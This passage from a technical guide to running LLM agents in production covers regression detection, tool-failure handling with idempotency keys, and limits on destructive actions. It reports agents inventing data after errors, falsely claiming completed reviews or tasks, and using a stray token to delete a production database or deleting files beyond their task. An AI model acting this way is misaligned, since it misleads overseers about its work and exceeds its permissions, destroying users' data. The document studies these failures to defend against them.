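The second change, which Anthropic shipped on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model its earlier reasoning on every turn, along with the rest of the conversation. The servers cache recently sent text, which makes repeated requests cheaper, but they drop it after a period of inactivity. The change was meant to clear the old reasoning once when a user resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, so that resuming would cost less. Instead, the harness cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. The agent continued with less and less record of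 why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The shortened requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

This change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in resumed sessions, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on 10 April.

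A harness test with an artificial clock could have caught the bug. The test would start a session, move the clock forward by 61 minutes, continue for three turns, and check that the third request still contained the reasoning from the first turn after the pause. It needs several turns because the faulty code worked as intended on the first one. Resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a corner case, are normal for some people. Willison (2026), in *An update on Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on his computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting there than in new sessions.

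The third change was a line in the prompt. Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in weeks of internal tests and released the line with the new model on 16 April. During the investigation, engineers removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. In one test, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 3% lower with the line, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April. A drop in one test out of several could be chance, but this one appeared with both models, and removing a line has little downside.

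The original tests were too narrow and may also have been too small. If the drop was from 90% to 87%, detecting it with 90% power would take about 1,900 independent trials per version. Catching it before release would have required the same broad tests, with enough trials to detect a difference of that size.

### Why users saw a vague decline

| Change | Dates | Who noticed it | Typical complaint |
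|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | People who kept the default on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 | The agent seems less intelligent |
| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | People who resumed idle sessions on the same models | The agent forgets and repeats itself |
| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | The code is worse |

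The first two changes overlapped for 12 days, and the third began six days after the second ended. A person who always started new sessions at the default setting would have seen a decline in early March and a recovery on 7 April. Someone who had chosen high effort but left sessions open overnight would have noticed nothing until 26 March. Their reports would have been accurate but contradictory. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but it could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff reproduced the problems.

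Averages also hide faults that affect only a small share of sessions. Suppose a bug lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, but only in the 10% of sessions that users resume after an hour. The overall rate falls only to 87%, which is easy to mistake for noise.

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, describes an earlier case of this pattern, in which three faults overlapped in the servers that run its models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had repeated trouble while others had none. The other two faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters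 into English answers, and the other sometimes dropped the most probable next token.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's engineers also failed to connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's load change, because the change seemed routine.

The two episodes differ for a company that builds on somebody else's model. The 2025 faults could have damaged the shop's refund agent even if the shop had changed nothing. The 2026 faults did not affect the plain model interface, but they affected the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents.

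### Anthropic's remedies

After the 2026 regressions, Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build. It also promised to run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's prompt, to keep measuring the effect of individual lines, and to restrict instructions written for one model to that model. Changes that could trade quality for something else now get a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual rollout.

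The company also improved its automated code review. When it later ran the tool on the faulty changes, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug if it could read all the relevant repositories, while Opus 4.6 did not.

These measures fit the first and third changes well. The second is harder to cover because Anthropic meant it purely to improve efficiency, and a team might not classify such a change as a risk to quality. In addition, most of the measures apply before release, not after it. In 2025 Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, but in 2026 it said users' reports had allowed it to identify the problems. A team that depends on such reports learns of a regression only after many people have had bad sessions.

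### Signals to log for each run

Production logs rarely contain the correct answer, but they do contain signs of trouble.

| Signal | What a rise may mean | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tool errors | A changed schema or a bug in the harness | An outage at a supplier |
| Identical calls within one run | The model no longer has the earlier result | A deliberate retry after a timeout |
| Tool calls per request | The agent is looking in the wrong places | Harder requests |
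| Abandoned sessions | Customers have given up | Customers got their answer and left |
| Corrections, such as "no, the other order" | The agent misreads requests | Vaguer requests |

*Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes how Cursor handles the first of these. Its harness sorts tool errors by cause, such as invalid arguments, a timeout or a provider outage. Cursor treats any error that fits no known category as a bug in the harness, and an alert goes out when the rate of such errors for any tool exceeds a fixed threshold. Expected errors are harder to judge. For example, a search may time out because the tool is slow or because the customer's codebase is huge. Cursor compares expected errors with a separate baseline for each tool and model, because models differ in how often they make mistakes with a given tool.

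Cursor also tracks the share of the agent's code that is still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals, and uses a language model to detect signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies. The shop could similarly track the share of refunds that staff have not had to correct within 30 days. It should also compare every promised refund with the refund table each day, because an agent that falsely reports success produces no tool error.

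Each record needs the manifest hash and details about the session, such as its length and idle time. If repeated calls had been rare in new Claude Code sessions but common in resumed ones, that would have pointed to the caching bug.

### Fixed tasks run every day

A rise in corrections may come from the agent or from its customers. To find out which, the shop can run the same tasks against the production system every day, using its own customer accounts and placing cheap orders. If the pass rate holds steady while corrections rise, either customers' requests have changed or the fault depends on something the tasks don't include. The tasks should therefore include a conversation that resumes after an hour and one with many turns. They must use the same public build, prompt and servers that customers use.

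Running a small set of tasks each day reveals only large drops in the success rate. With 50 tasks, one trial each and a success rate of 90%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for one day and 3 for a week of runs combined.

Cheaper checks can detect that a hosted model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requested a single token and its probability from 189 model services every hour. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of ten providers. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. The shop could run its full regression suite on the day it receives such an alert.

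### A running-total alarm

An alarm that looks at each day separately misses small, lasting changes. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds them up. The method goes back to work by the statistician E. S. Page in 1954, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same framework to language models. The running total on day *t* is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *μ* − *k*)

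where *x*ₜ is the day's value, *μ* is the normal level and *k* is an allowance for noise, usually half the rise that the team wants to detect. The total can't fall below zero, so a good month doesn't offset a bad week.

Suppose customers normally correct the refund agent in 4.0% of sessions, the daily rate has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the shop wants to detect a rise of 0.5 points. It sets *k* to 0.25 and the alarm level to 2.0. Each day it adds the correction rate minus 4.25 (the normal rate plus *k*) to a running total. In this invented series, a fault begins on day 5.

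| Day | Sessions with a correction | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0 |
| 5 | 4.7% | 0.45 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 0.60 |
| 7 | 4.9% | 1.25 |
| 8 | 4.3% | 1.30 |
| 9 | 4.8% | 1.85 |
| 10 | 4.6% | 2.20 (alarm) |

An alarm set at three standard deviations above normal, or 5.5%, would not have gone off on any of these days. The running total also gives a rough date for the change, because it was last at zero on day 4.

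A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but delays detection. If the daily values vary independently and follow a normal distribution, a level of 2.0 produces a false alarm about every 340 days and detects a lasting rise of 0.5 points after about 8 days on average. A level of 2.5 produces a false alarm about every 940 days and takes about 10 days to detect the same rise. A team that watches 20 independent signals at a level of 2.0 can expect a false alarm every two or three weeks.

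These figures also assume that the shop knows the normal level. If the true level is 4.1% instead of 4.0%, false alarms come about every 100 days. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) argues that having to know the normal level makes the classic thresholds impractical for the raw inputs and outputs of generative AI, and develops alternatives that work without it. A daily count is easier to handle, but the shop should still estimate its baseline from several months of data and allow for weekdays and seasons.

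A real change in the average can also be harmless. A personal blog post, *Harness regressions are not model regressions*, describes an alarm triggered by a 0.067 drop in an agent's average grade, far too large to be chance. The recent period contained more short monitoring sessions, which tend to get lower grades, and fewer long programming sessions. Within each category, the grades were healthy. The refund agent needs separate totals for damaged goods, late parcels and wrong sizes, or a clothing sale that brings more wrong-size requests will look like a regression.

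### Reading sessions without reading everyone's

Counts show that something has changed, but someone usually has to read trajectories to find out what. Anthropic recommends reading a sample every week. A random sample of 100 sessions will usually miss a fault that affects 0.3% of sessions, so the shop can also read sessions with repeated calls or corrections. It should estimate failure rates only from the random sample.

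Customers' messages contain addresses, complaints and sometimes medical details, so reviewers should not have unrestricted access to them. In 2025, Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not reported as feedback. This protected users but kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. The shop can ease this conflict by replacing names and addresses with consistent placeholders, giving a few trained reviewers access for a limited time, and using counts that don't require message text. If a language model reads the sessions, fewer people see them, but the shop is still processing personal data and needs a lawful basis for doing so.

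Another option is to let users choose what to share. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, describes reading five sessions that a user had identified by feedback number. Every request in the logs had used high effort, which ruled out the changed default as the cause. On the turns where the model had invented facts, it had produced no reasoning. Five sessions from one dissatisfied user were enough to reject one explanation and suggest another, but not to estimate how common the problem was.

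### What complaints can establish

User complaints are also weak evidence of a regression. Anthropic describes user feedback as sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems, and says users rarely explain why something failed. Complaints increase when a product gains users or when a complaint gets wide attention online.

Some users gather much better evidence of regressions than others. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from reading code first to editing it first. This symptom fits the causes Anthropic identified.

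The evidence for the cause of the decline was weaker than the evidence for the decline itself. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) presents an analysis with the same figures, written by Claude, that links the decline to a change that hid the model's reasoning from view. bcherny replied that this change affected only the display. The comparison also had a weak baseline, because Claude had deleted the logs for January, the last month in which the agent had worked as expected, and only summary data remained.

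Users often blame the model when the harness is at fault. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming agent, with the same model on 50 tasks. The success rate did not improve significantly, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every quality regression it documented had passed all the project's automated checks.

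Complaints can also increase without a major fault. In autumn 2025, users increasingly reported that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes a full-time investigation that found several small problems but no single large one. Teams therefore have good reason to investigate a surge in complaints, but it is a poor basis for choosing what to fix.

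### Swapping one item at a time

After an alarm or review reveals a problem, reading the failed trajectory is often not enough to find the cause. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) cites earlier work on multi-agent runs in which attempts to identify the responsible agent were correct 53.5% of the time, and attempts to identify the decisive step 14.2% of the time. An experiment is more reliable because it shows whether removing the suspected cause removes the fault.

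In the refund example, the running total suggests a change around day 5. The manifests show that the prompt, the harness and the order service all changed that day. Engineers build test tasks from requests that customers had to correct, run the complete old and new versions to confirm the difference, and then restore the old prompt, harness and order service one at a time. Telling a 95% success rate from an 85% one takes about 150 trials per configuration.

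| Configuration | Successes in 150 trials |
|---|---|
| Everything old | 143 (95%) |
| Everything new | 128 (85%) |
| New, with the old prompt | 129 (86%) |
| New, with the old harness | 142 (95%) |
| New, with the old order service | 127 (85%) |

The new harness is the cause. If it contains 16 separate code changes, the engineers can find the faulty one in four rounds by testing a version with the first eight, then halving the remaining candidates each time. If the complete new version had done as well as the old one, they would have had to look for a condition missing from the test, such as an idle hour or a particular server.

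The Codex team tested suspected causes in much the same way. It first removed more than 60 feature flags, because each one multiplied the number of configurations to consider. It then ran tests on successive versions of the program, with and without web search, on two months of prompt changes, and on each type of hardware. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. The team also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model and concluded that they were harmless.

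Swapping single items can mislead engineers when the items interact. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the ranking of harnesses changes with the model, so a harness that works well with one model may be a poor match for its successor. Two changes may also do harm only in combination. Restoring either one then removes the fault, so each looks like the sole cause. Anthropic's length limit lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes. With three changed items, engineers can test all eight combinations in 1,200 trials, which costs $60 at 5 cents each. If there are two separate faults, restoring one item recovers only part of the loss, and the engineers have to keep searching after the first fix.

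A workaround for one bug can also hide a deeper one. In 2024 Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper bug.

### Turning a failure into a permanent test

A fixed fault can return when someone rewrites the same code, so the team should add a test for each confirmed failure. The test belongs in the layer that can detect the fault with the fewest resources. Testing for the caching bug requires only the harness, an artificial clock and scripted model replies, while detecting a prompt line that lowers quality by 3% requires a large set of live tasks. If a failure depends on a particular sequence of calls, the team can keep a recording of the incident and replay it after every code change, as Chawla and Koul propose.

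A person should write down the correct outcome, even if a language model writes the test code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put 60,780 faults into 145 past code changes and had language models write regression tests for the resulting code. The tests treated between 8.4% and 16.9% of the faults as expected behaviour, which happened more often than the tests revealed faults. If the refund agent wrongly includes the delivery charge in a refund, a generated test may require that amount, and the correct fix will then look like a regression. The team should run each new test on both the faulty and repaired versions, and accept it only if the faulty version fails.

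## Handling tool calls that fail or whose result is unknown

Even an agent with no regressions will sometimes call a service that is down, is slow or returns wrong results. The right response depends on the kind of failure. Repeating a failed order lookup is harmless, but repeating a refund request may pay the customer twice.

### Six kinds of failure

| What goes wrong | Example | What the harness should do | What the model should be told |
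|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected arguments | The amount arrives as text | Run nothing and allow a few corrected calls | Which field is wrong and what form it needs |
| Refused permission | The payment service rejects the agent's credentials | Alert staff and don't retry | The call can't succeed, so tell the customer and don't look for another route |
| Timeout on a lookup | `find_order` doesn't respond within ten seconds | Retry a few times with growing delays | The order service is unavailable (never "no order found") |
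| Partial result | The reply contains 20 of a customer's 35 orders | Fetch the rest or label the result incomplete | "20 of 35 orders" |
| Stale or wrong data that looks valid | A stored copy of the policy still allows 30 days | Check its age and compare it with a second record | The date of the data and any contradiction |
| Lost confirmation | The service pays a refund, but its reply never arrives | Record the outcome as unknown and resolve it with the service | The outcome is unknown, so don't pay again or promise anything |

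Partial results are easy to overlook because the call succeeds. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) reports an audit of scientific tools in which many failures occurred because a working service returned only some of the relevant fields or pages.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) sorts errors by the right next step, which may be to repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Models often choose badly when they get only the error message. After a temporary error, for example, five of the six open models in the first experiment repeated the call in at most 37% of cases.

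After a tool call failed, a short note stating the right next step helped models recover. The best version overall kept the failed call in the conversation and added the note in a new message after it. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with faulty tools, this version raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones. Replacing the failed call with the note was risky, because Llama-3.3-70B then stopped after only 2% of the errors that no retry could fix, compared with 95% normally.

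The software in this experiment had to infer the type of error from its wording, and it gave the right advice for only 30% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A version that was given the type did a further 17 to 19 points better. The shop's harness usually has access to the reason a call failed, so it should state the error type instead of passing on raw error text. It should not copy the study's advice to retry after temporary errors, because Woo and colleagues limit that advice to calls that only read data or are otherwise safe to repeat.

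### How one refund becomes two

Suppose a customer's $60 lamp arrives broken, and the payment service pays the refund but its reply to the agent gets lost. If the agent retries with the same *idempotency key*, a unique label on the request that lets the service ignore duplicates, the customer won't be refunded twice.

| Time | Without a key | With a key |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness requests a $60 refund | The harness saves the key `claim-881-lamp` and sends it with the request |
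| 10:00:04 | The service pays $60, but the reply gets lost | The service pays $60 and stores the result under the key, but the reply gets lost |
| 10:00:10 | The harness stops waiting and reports a timeout | The harness stops waiting and records the outcome as unknown |
| 10:00:12 | The model requests the refund again, and the service pays another $60 | The harness repeats the request with the same key, and the service returns the stored result |
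| Total paid | $120 | $60 |

The harness's price check doesn't prevent the second payment, because each request is for $60 and the harness has no record that the first one succeeded. With a key, the harness can retry safely without checking whether the first request arrived. The service returns the earlier result if it did, and otherwise makes the payment.

The harness has to create the idempotency key because the model can't be relied on to reuse it when retrying a request. The model may generate a new key for the second attempt, which allows a double payment, or copy an old key into a different refund, which the service would then treat as a duplicate and never pay. A retry function that generates a new key for each attempt also allows double payments. The harness should save the key before it sends the request, so that the key survives a crash.

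In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tested this by replaying recorded model requests against a small test service and dropping or delaying the replies. Three simpler set-ups without idempotency keys each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full set-up never repeated it. The trials reused only 12 cases, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often real agents would repeat an action.

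Xu computed each key from an action number and the call's arguments. That was safe in the experiment because repeated requests were identical, but a live model might request a $60 refund first and then $59.99 when it retries after the timeout. If the amount is part of the key, the service will treat the retry as a new refund. The shop should build the key from the customer's claim and the item, and the service should reject any request that reuses a key with a different amount. A second damaged lamp needs its own claim number, or the service will treat its refund as a duplicate.

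### Why checking first is weaker

An agent that checks for an existing refund before paying again can still pay twice. Suppose the payment service is busy and takes 30 seconds to record a refund. The harness gives up after 10 seconds, finds no refund at 12, and pays again at 13, so both payments go through. Two copies of the agent working on the same complaint can also pay twice if both check before either one pays.

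The check is much safer if the service performs it as part of the payment, for example by accepting a refund only while the item's status is "not refunded". In all 34 trials where Xu's simpler set-ups did not repeat the action, the service changed a case's status only if the status still had the expected earlier value, so it rejected the second request.

Looking up the record still helps establish what happened. When the experiment kept the keys but disabled the lookup, the agent never repeated an action, but the outcome remained unknown in every completed trial. The full set-up resolved every outcome.

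It also ran at about one-seventh the speed of the simplest set-up, partly because it saves a record at each stage. Even on the slower of two machines, it handled three actions per second, or about 260,000 a day, which is ample for a shop with 2,000 refund requests. Record store failures are a bigger concern. In 75 of 100 trials with these failures, the system left the action unresolved because it does not mark an action complete without a record.

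### Services without keys

When an agent does not know whether a $60 payment to a customer went through, it can make three harmful guesses, as Trofimov and Novikov (2026) explain in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. If it pays again, the customer may get $120. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the customer may get nothing. If it tries to reverse the payment, it may charge the customer for $60 that never arrived. The caller's code alone cannot remove all three risks and also settle the matter promptly. The service has to either return the original result when it receives a repeated request or provide a reliable way to look up the outcome.

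Many services that lack keys still accept a reference number or a note, where the harness can put its claim number. The harness should block any other refund for the same item, wait longer than the service's maximum processing time, and then search for that number. If the refund is missing, the harness can try once more. If the search is inconclusive, an employee should compare the claim with the payment company's daily statement.

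The Model Context Protocol lets a tool's owner mark the tool as safe to repeat, but the mark is only a hint and supplies no idempotency key. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 74% had at least one of the protocol's four standard hints. One publisher accounted for 45% of the tools, and excluding that publisher's tools lowered the share to 53%. A developer therefore has to read each payment tool's documentation and test what a repeated request does.

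### Retries and circuit breakers

For failures that are safe to retry, the harness should limit the number of attempts and wait longer before each one. A common rule is to wait a random time of up to 2 seconds before the first retry, 4 before the second and 8 before the third. The randomness keeps thousands of callers from retrying at the same moment. If a service specifies a wait time, as many do when a caller exceeds its rate limit, the harness should use that instead.

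Retries can turn a brief slowdown into a long outage, a problem engineers call a retry storm. Suppose the order service can handle 100 lookups per second and normally receives 80. If it slows down and callers send each failed lookup up to four times, it may receive 320 per second and stay overloaded after the original fault has gone. Retries in different layers multiply. If the network library, the harness and the model each try three times, one lookup can produce 27 requests. Only one layer should retry, and for the refund agent that should be the harness.

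A circuit breaker temporarily stops calls to a failing service. For example, the harness might stop calling the order service for 30 seconds if half of the last 20 calls failed, then send one test call and resume only if it succeeds. The breaker should count timeouts and server errors but ignore calls rejected for invalid arguments. Otherwise, a model that keeps sending malformed calls could block the order service for every customer.

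A breaker also blocks some calls that would have succeeded, and the model may give up too early when it learns that a tool is unavailable. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) gave agents a single fault partway through a task, after which the tools worked again. When the fault was a report that a tool was unavailable, agents reached the expected final state in 39.9% of trials, whereas two runs without any fault agreed 63.3% of the time. For a 30-second pause, the harness should probably wait and try again before telling the model anything.

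### Caps and fallbacks

Agents can also get stuck when no service is overloaded. In the group of Kraishan's trials where this was most common, the agent called one tool at least three times in a row after the fault in 22.2% of trials, though rarely with identical arguments. A check for identical calls would miss most of these loops, so the harness needs a cap on total steps. It also needs caps on time, in case a tool never responds, and on the cost of model calls.

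A cap can do harm by stopping a task halfway. For example, an agent might cancel a replacement lamp and reach its limit of 12 passes before it issues the refund, leaving the customer with neither. The harness should check that enough passes and time remain before it allows the first change, and reserve a few passes to finish the task and write to the customer. If it must still stop, it should save its progress and any idempotency keys so that an employee or a later run can continue. An opinion piece by a software executive, TechRadar's *Trustworthy AI starts with surviving production failures*, recommends saving progress at each step for this reason. If the time limit expires during a payment, the outcome is unknown, and the harness should treat it like a lost confirmation.

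When a service stays down, the harness can fall back to a simpler one. A stored copy of the refund policy may be good enough for answering questions but too out of date for deciding on payments. Switching to a second payment company after a timeout is dangerous because the first company may have already paid the refund, and the second doesn't have the first's keys, so it would pay again. The harness should switch only for refunds it has not yet sent to the first company.

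The last fallback is an employee, but a long outage can send hundreds of requests to a small team at once. The shop can reduce the load by holding non-urgent requests until the service recovers. For urgent ones, the employee needs a list of which steps succeeded, which failed and which have an unknown outcome. Without it, the employee may well pay the $60 again.

### Invented results and false reports

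Some agents respond to an error by inventing the missing data. Woo and colleagues gave a programming agent six tasks in which it had to download data from a service that refused access. With one model, the agent invented a result file in a third of its runs, and with another model, in half. When the researchers' software added a note that the error was permanent, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The sample is small, but such a note is easy to add.

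An agent may also work around an error in a way the shop doesn't want. If `issue_refund` fails, the refund agent might give store credit or ask the customer for bank details. The error message should list the permitted alternatives, and the harness should block the others.

False reports of success are more common and often occur without a visible error. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents based on 12 recent models to review sets of files small enough to fit in the models' input. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 53% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed that its review was complete; in 27% it did not mention the gap, and in only 20% it disclosed the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that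 had opened every file.

Agents also often mistake an intermediate step for the final result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but it had put the code on a different branch from the one the requested change used. A refund agent makes a similar mistake if it tells the customer that the money has arrived when the payment service has only queued the refund.

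Agents are especially easy to mislead when a tool wrongly reports success. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with an airline booking tool that confirmed changes it had not made. The agent relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs, and in 57 of those it never saw the unchanged booking. GPT-5.6-luna read the booking again before relying on it in all 29 of its runs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in none of its 30.

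When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, the number of runs that relied on the false confirmation rose from 76 to all 115. Even with the cue, most runs relied on the false confirmation. Kraishan found no benefit from a general instruction to check every result, so it may help to name the record that the agent should read. Seventeen agents saw the unchanged booking and still relied on the confirmation, and 14 of them were still relying on it at the end.

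The shop should therefore have a program check the outcome. Before the harness sends a message that promises a refund, it can read the payment ledger and compare the customer, order and amount. This check should not rely on the reply from `issue_refund`, because that reply may be wrong. Asking another language model to judge the outcome from the wording of the conversation works poorly. Advani found that when people reviewed the 10% of runs a model grader ranked as most suspicious, they caught 13% of the false successes. A simple text classifier raised this to 72%, but half of the runs it selected were false alarms.

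If the outcome is still unknown, the agent should say so. After the lost confirmation, it could write: "I've requested a $60 refund for your lamp, but the payment service hasn't confirmed it. We'll check and email you by tomorrow evening. You don't need to request it again." The harness should fill in the amount and status from its own records. It should also schedule the check, because the agent may no longer be running when the check is due. Tests should grade this message higher than a false promise, even though neither run has completed the refund.

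### Fault-injection experiments

Fault injection usually relies on a small program between the agent and its tools that can delay a reply, replace it with an error or change a number in it. Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with such a program, using six models on 24 tasks. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault, so some of the apparent detections probably happened by chance. Reasoning models noticed fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their plans more often, but there was no clear difference in recovery.

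*AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap. The five agents it tested passed an average of 8.6 to 10 out of 10 tests when the fault was in a tool's execution, but 4.2 to 5.2 when the tool returned bad data. A refund agent is therefore more likely to cope with an order service that is down than with one that returns the wrong price.

Estimates of how much tool faults hurt agents' performance depend heavily on how long the faults last. In *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents in four simulated businesses passed 98.75% of runs with temporary timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits. Each fault type had 80 runs, so the difference is only four runs, and the models tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) are now old. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its faults were based on problem reports from 1,774 public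 tool projects, and 91% of them were permanent. Across 1,350 runs, the average task score was 8.08 out of 10 without faults and 3.23 with them.

Public reports probably overstate the share of permanent faults, since developers rarely report a problem that disappears after a minute, so the experiment is more useful as a stress test than as a forecast. The larger of its two models lost at least as large a share of its score as the smaller one, which suggests that teams can't count on a stronger model to make up for poor error handling.

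Other testing tools target different parts of the system. ToolFuzz uses a language model to generate queries that test whether tools work reliably, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes AgentChaos, which alters the model provider's replies, and MAS-FIRE, which includes faults in the messages between agents.

Few developers run such tests. The Tangent study showed that tests of open-source agents seldom cover resilience, and Huo and colleagues point out that agent frameworks rarely provide a way to inject faults.

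The shop can write its most important fault test without special software. A simulated payment service pays the $60 refund but drops its reply, and a scripted model requests the refund again. The test checks that the ledger contains exactly one refund. Other versions of the test crash the harness just before it sends the request, just after the service pays, and just before the harness saves the result. After each restart, the ledger should show exactly one $60 refund.

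## Limiting and undoing the damage an agent can do

Some of the worst damage comes from tool calls that succeed but that nobody wanted. The service carries out the request and reports success, so retries and error messages don't help. The harm depends on what the agent had access to and whether someone can reverse the action.

### Three deletions in 2026

On 24 April 2026, an agent took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to the founder's account, Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.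 It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request, which Railway carried out without asking for confirmation.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway disputes this. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could limit a token to a workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account and Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious. None of the levels Abdelwahab lists limits a token to one operation, such as changing domains, so even the narrowest token that could manage production domains might have been able to delete production data.

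PocketOS also lacked a delay on deletions. Customers who deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions through its programming interface (API) took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a database lost on 13 April.

Crane's post, written before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered, reported that the backups had been in the deleted volume. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. The 48-hour window now covers the API too.

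The second case rests on the word of one developer, who wrote on Reddit in September 2026 that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live Windows project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the post has since disappeared. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, and that ten earlier tasks had gone well.

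*«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) describes an agent whose eleventh task was to rebuild a test copy of a project. The agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy, which contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like folders but lead to another place on the disk. The script followed them into the live project. Of the 55,550 files it deleted, only 7,332 belonged to the old copy. It also damaged the project's local version history, and the developer had no current copy elsewhere. Antipov found no independent confirmation of the loss. If the account is accurate, the project lacked two safeguards, write protection on the originals and a backup on another system.

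In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus after asking Claude to renumber pages. He recovered the files through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Карпенко (2026), in *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude*, quotes Baude's post on X saying that it happened while he was at lunch. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model version nor the way it reached the files is public, so the exact cause is unclear. The missing barrier was a limit on what Claude could delete, since a task about one old set of notes needed no permission to delete anything else. Dropbox's old versions survived because they were out of Claude's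 reach.

### Sorting actions before choosing controls

These cases show that the same command can be harmless or disastrous, depending on its target and on what copies exist. A team should therefore classify each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do. Because only dramatic failures reach the press, the cases don't indicate how often agents delete the wrong thing.

| Class | Example for the refund agent | How to undo it | Suitable control |
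|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Look up an order | Nothing to restore, but a disclosed address stays disclosed | A credential that opens only this customer's orders |
| Easily reversed | Add a note to a claim | Restore the earlier version | Version history, without approval |
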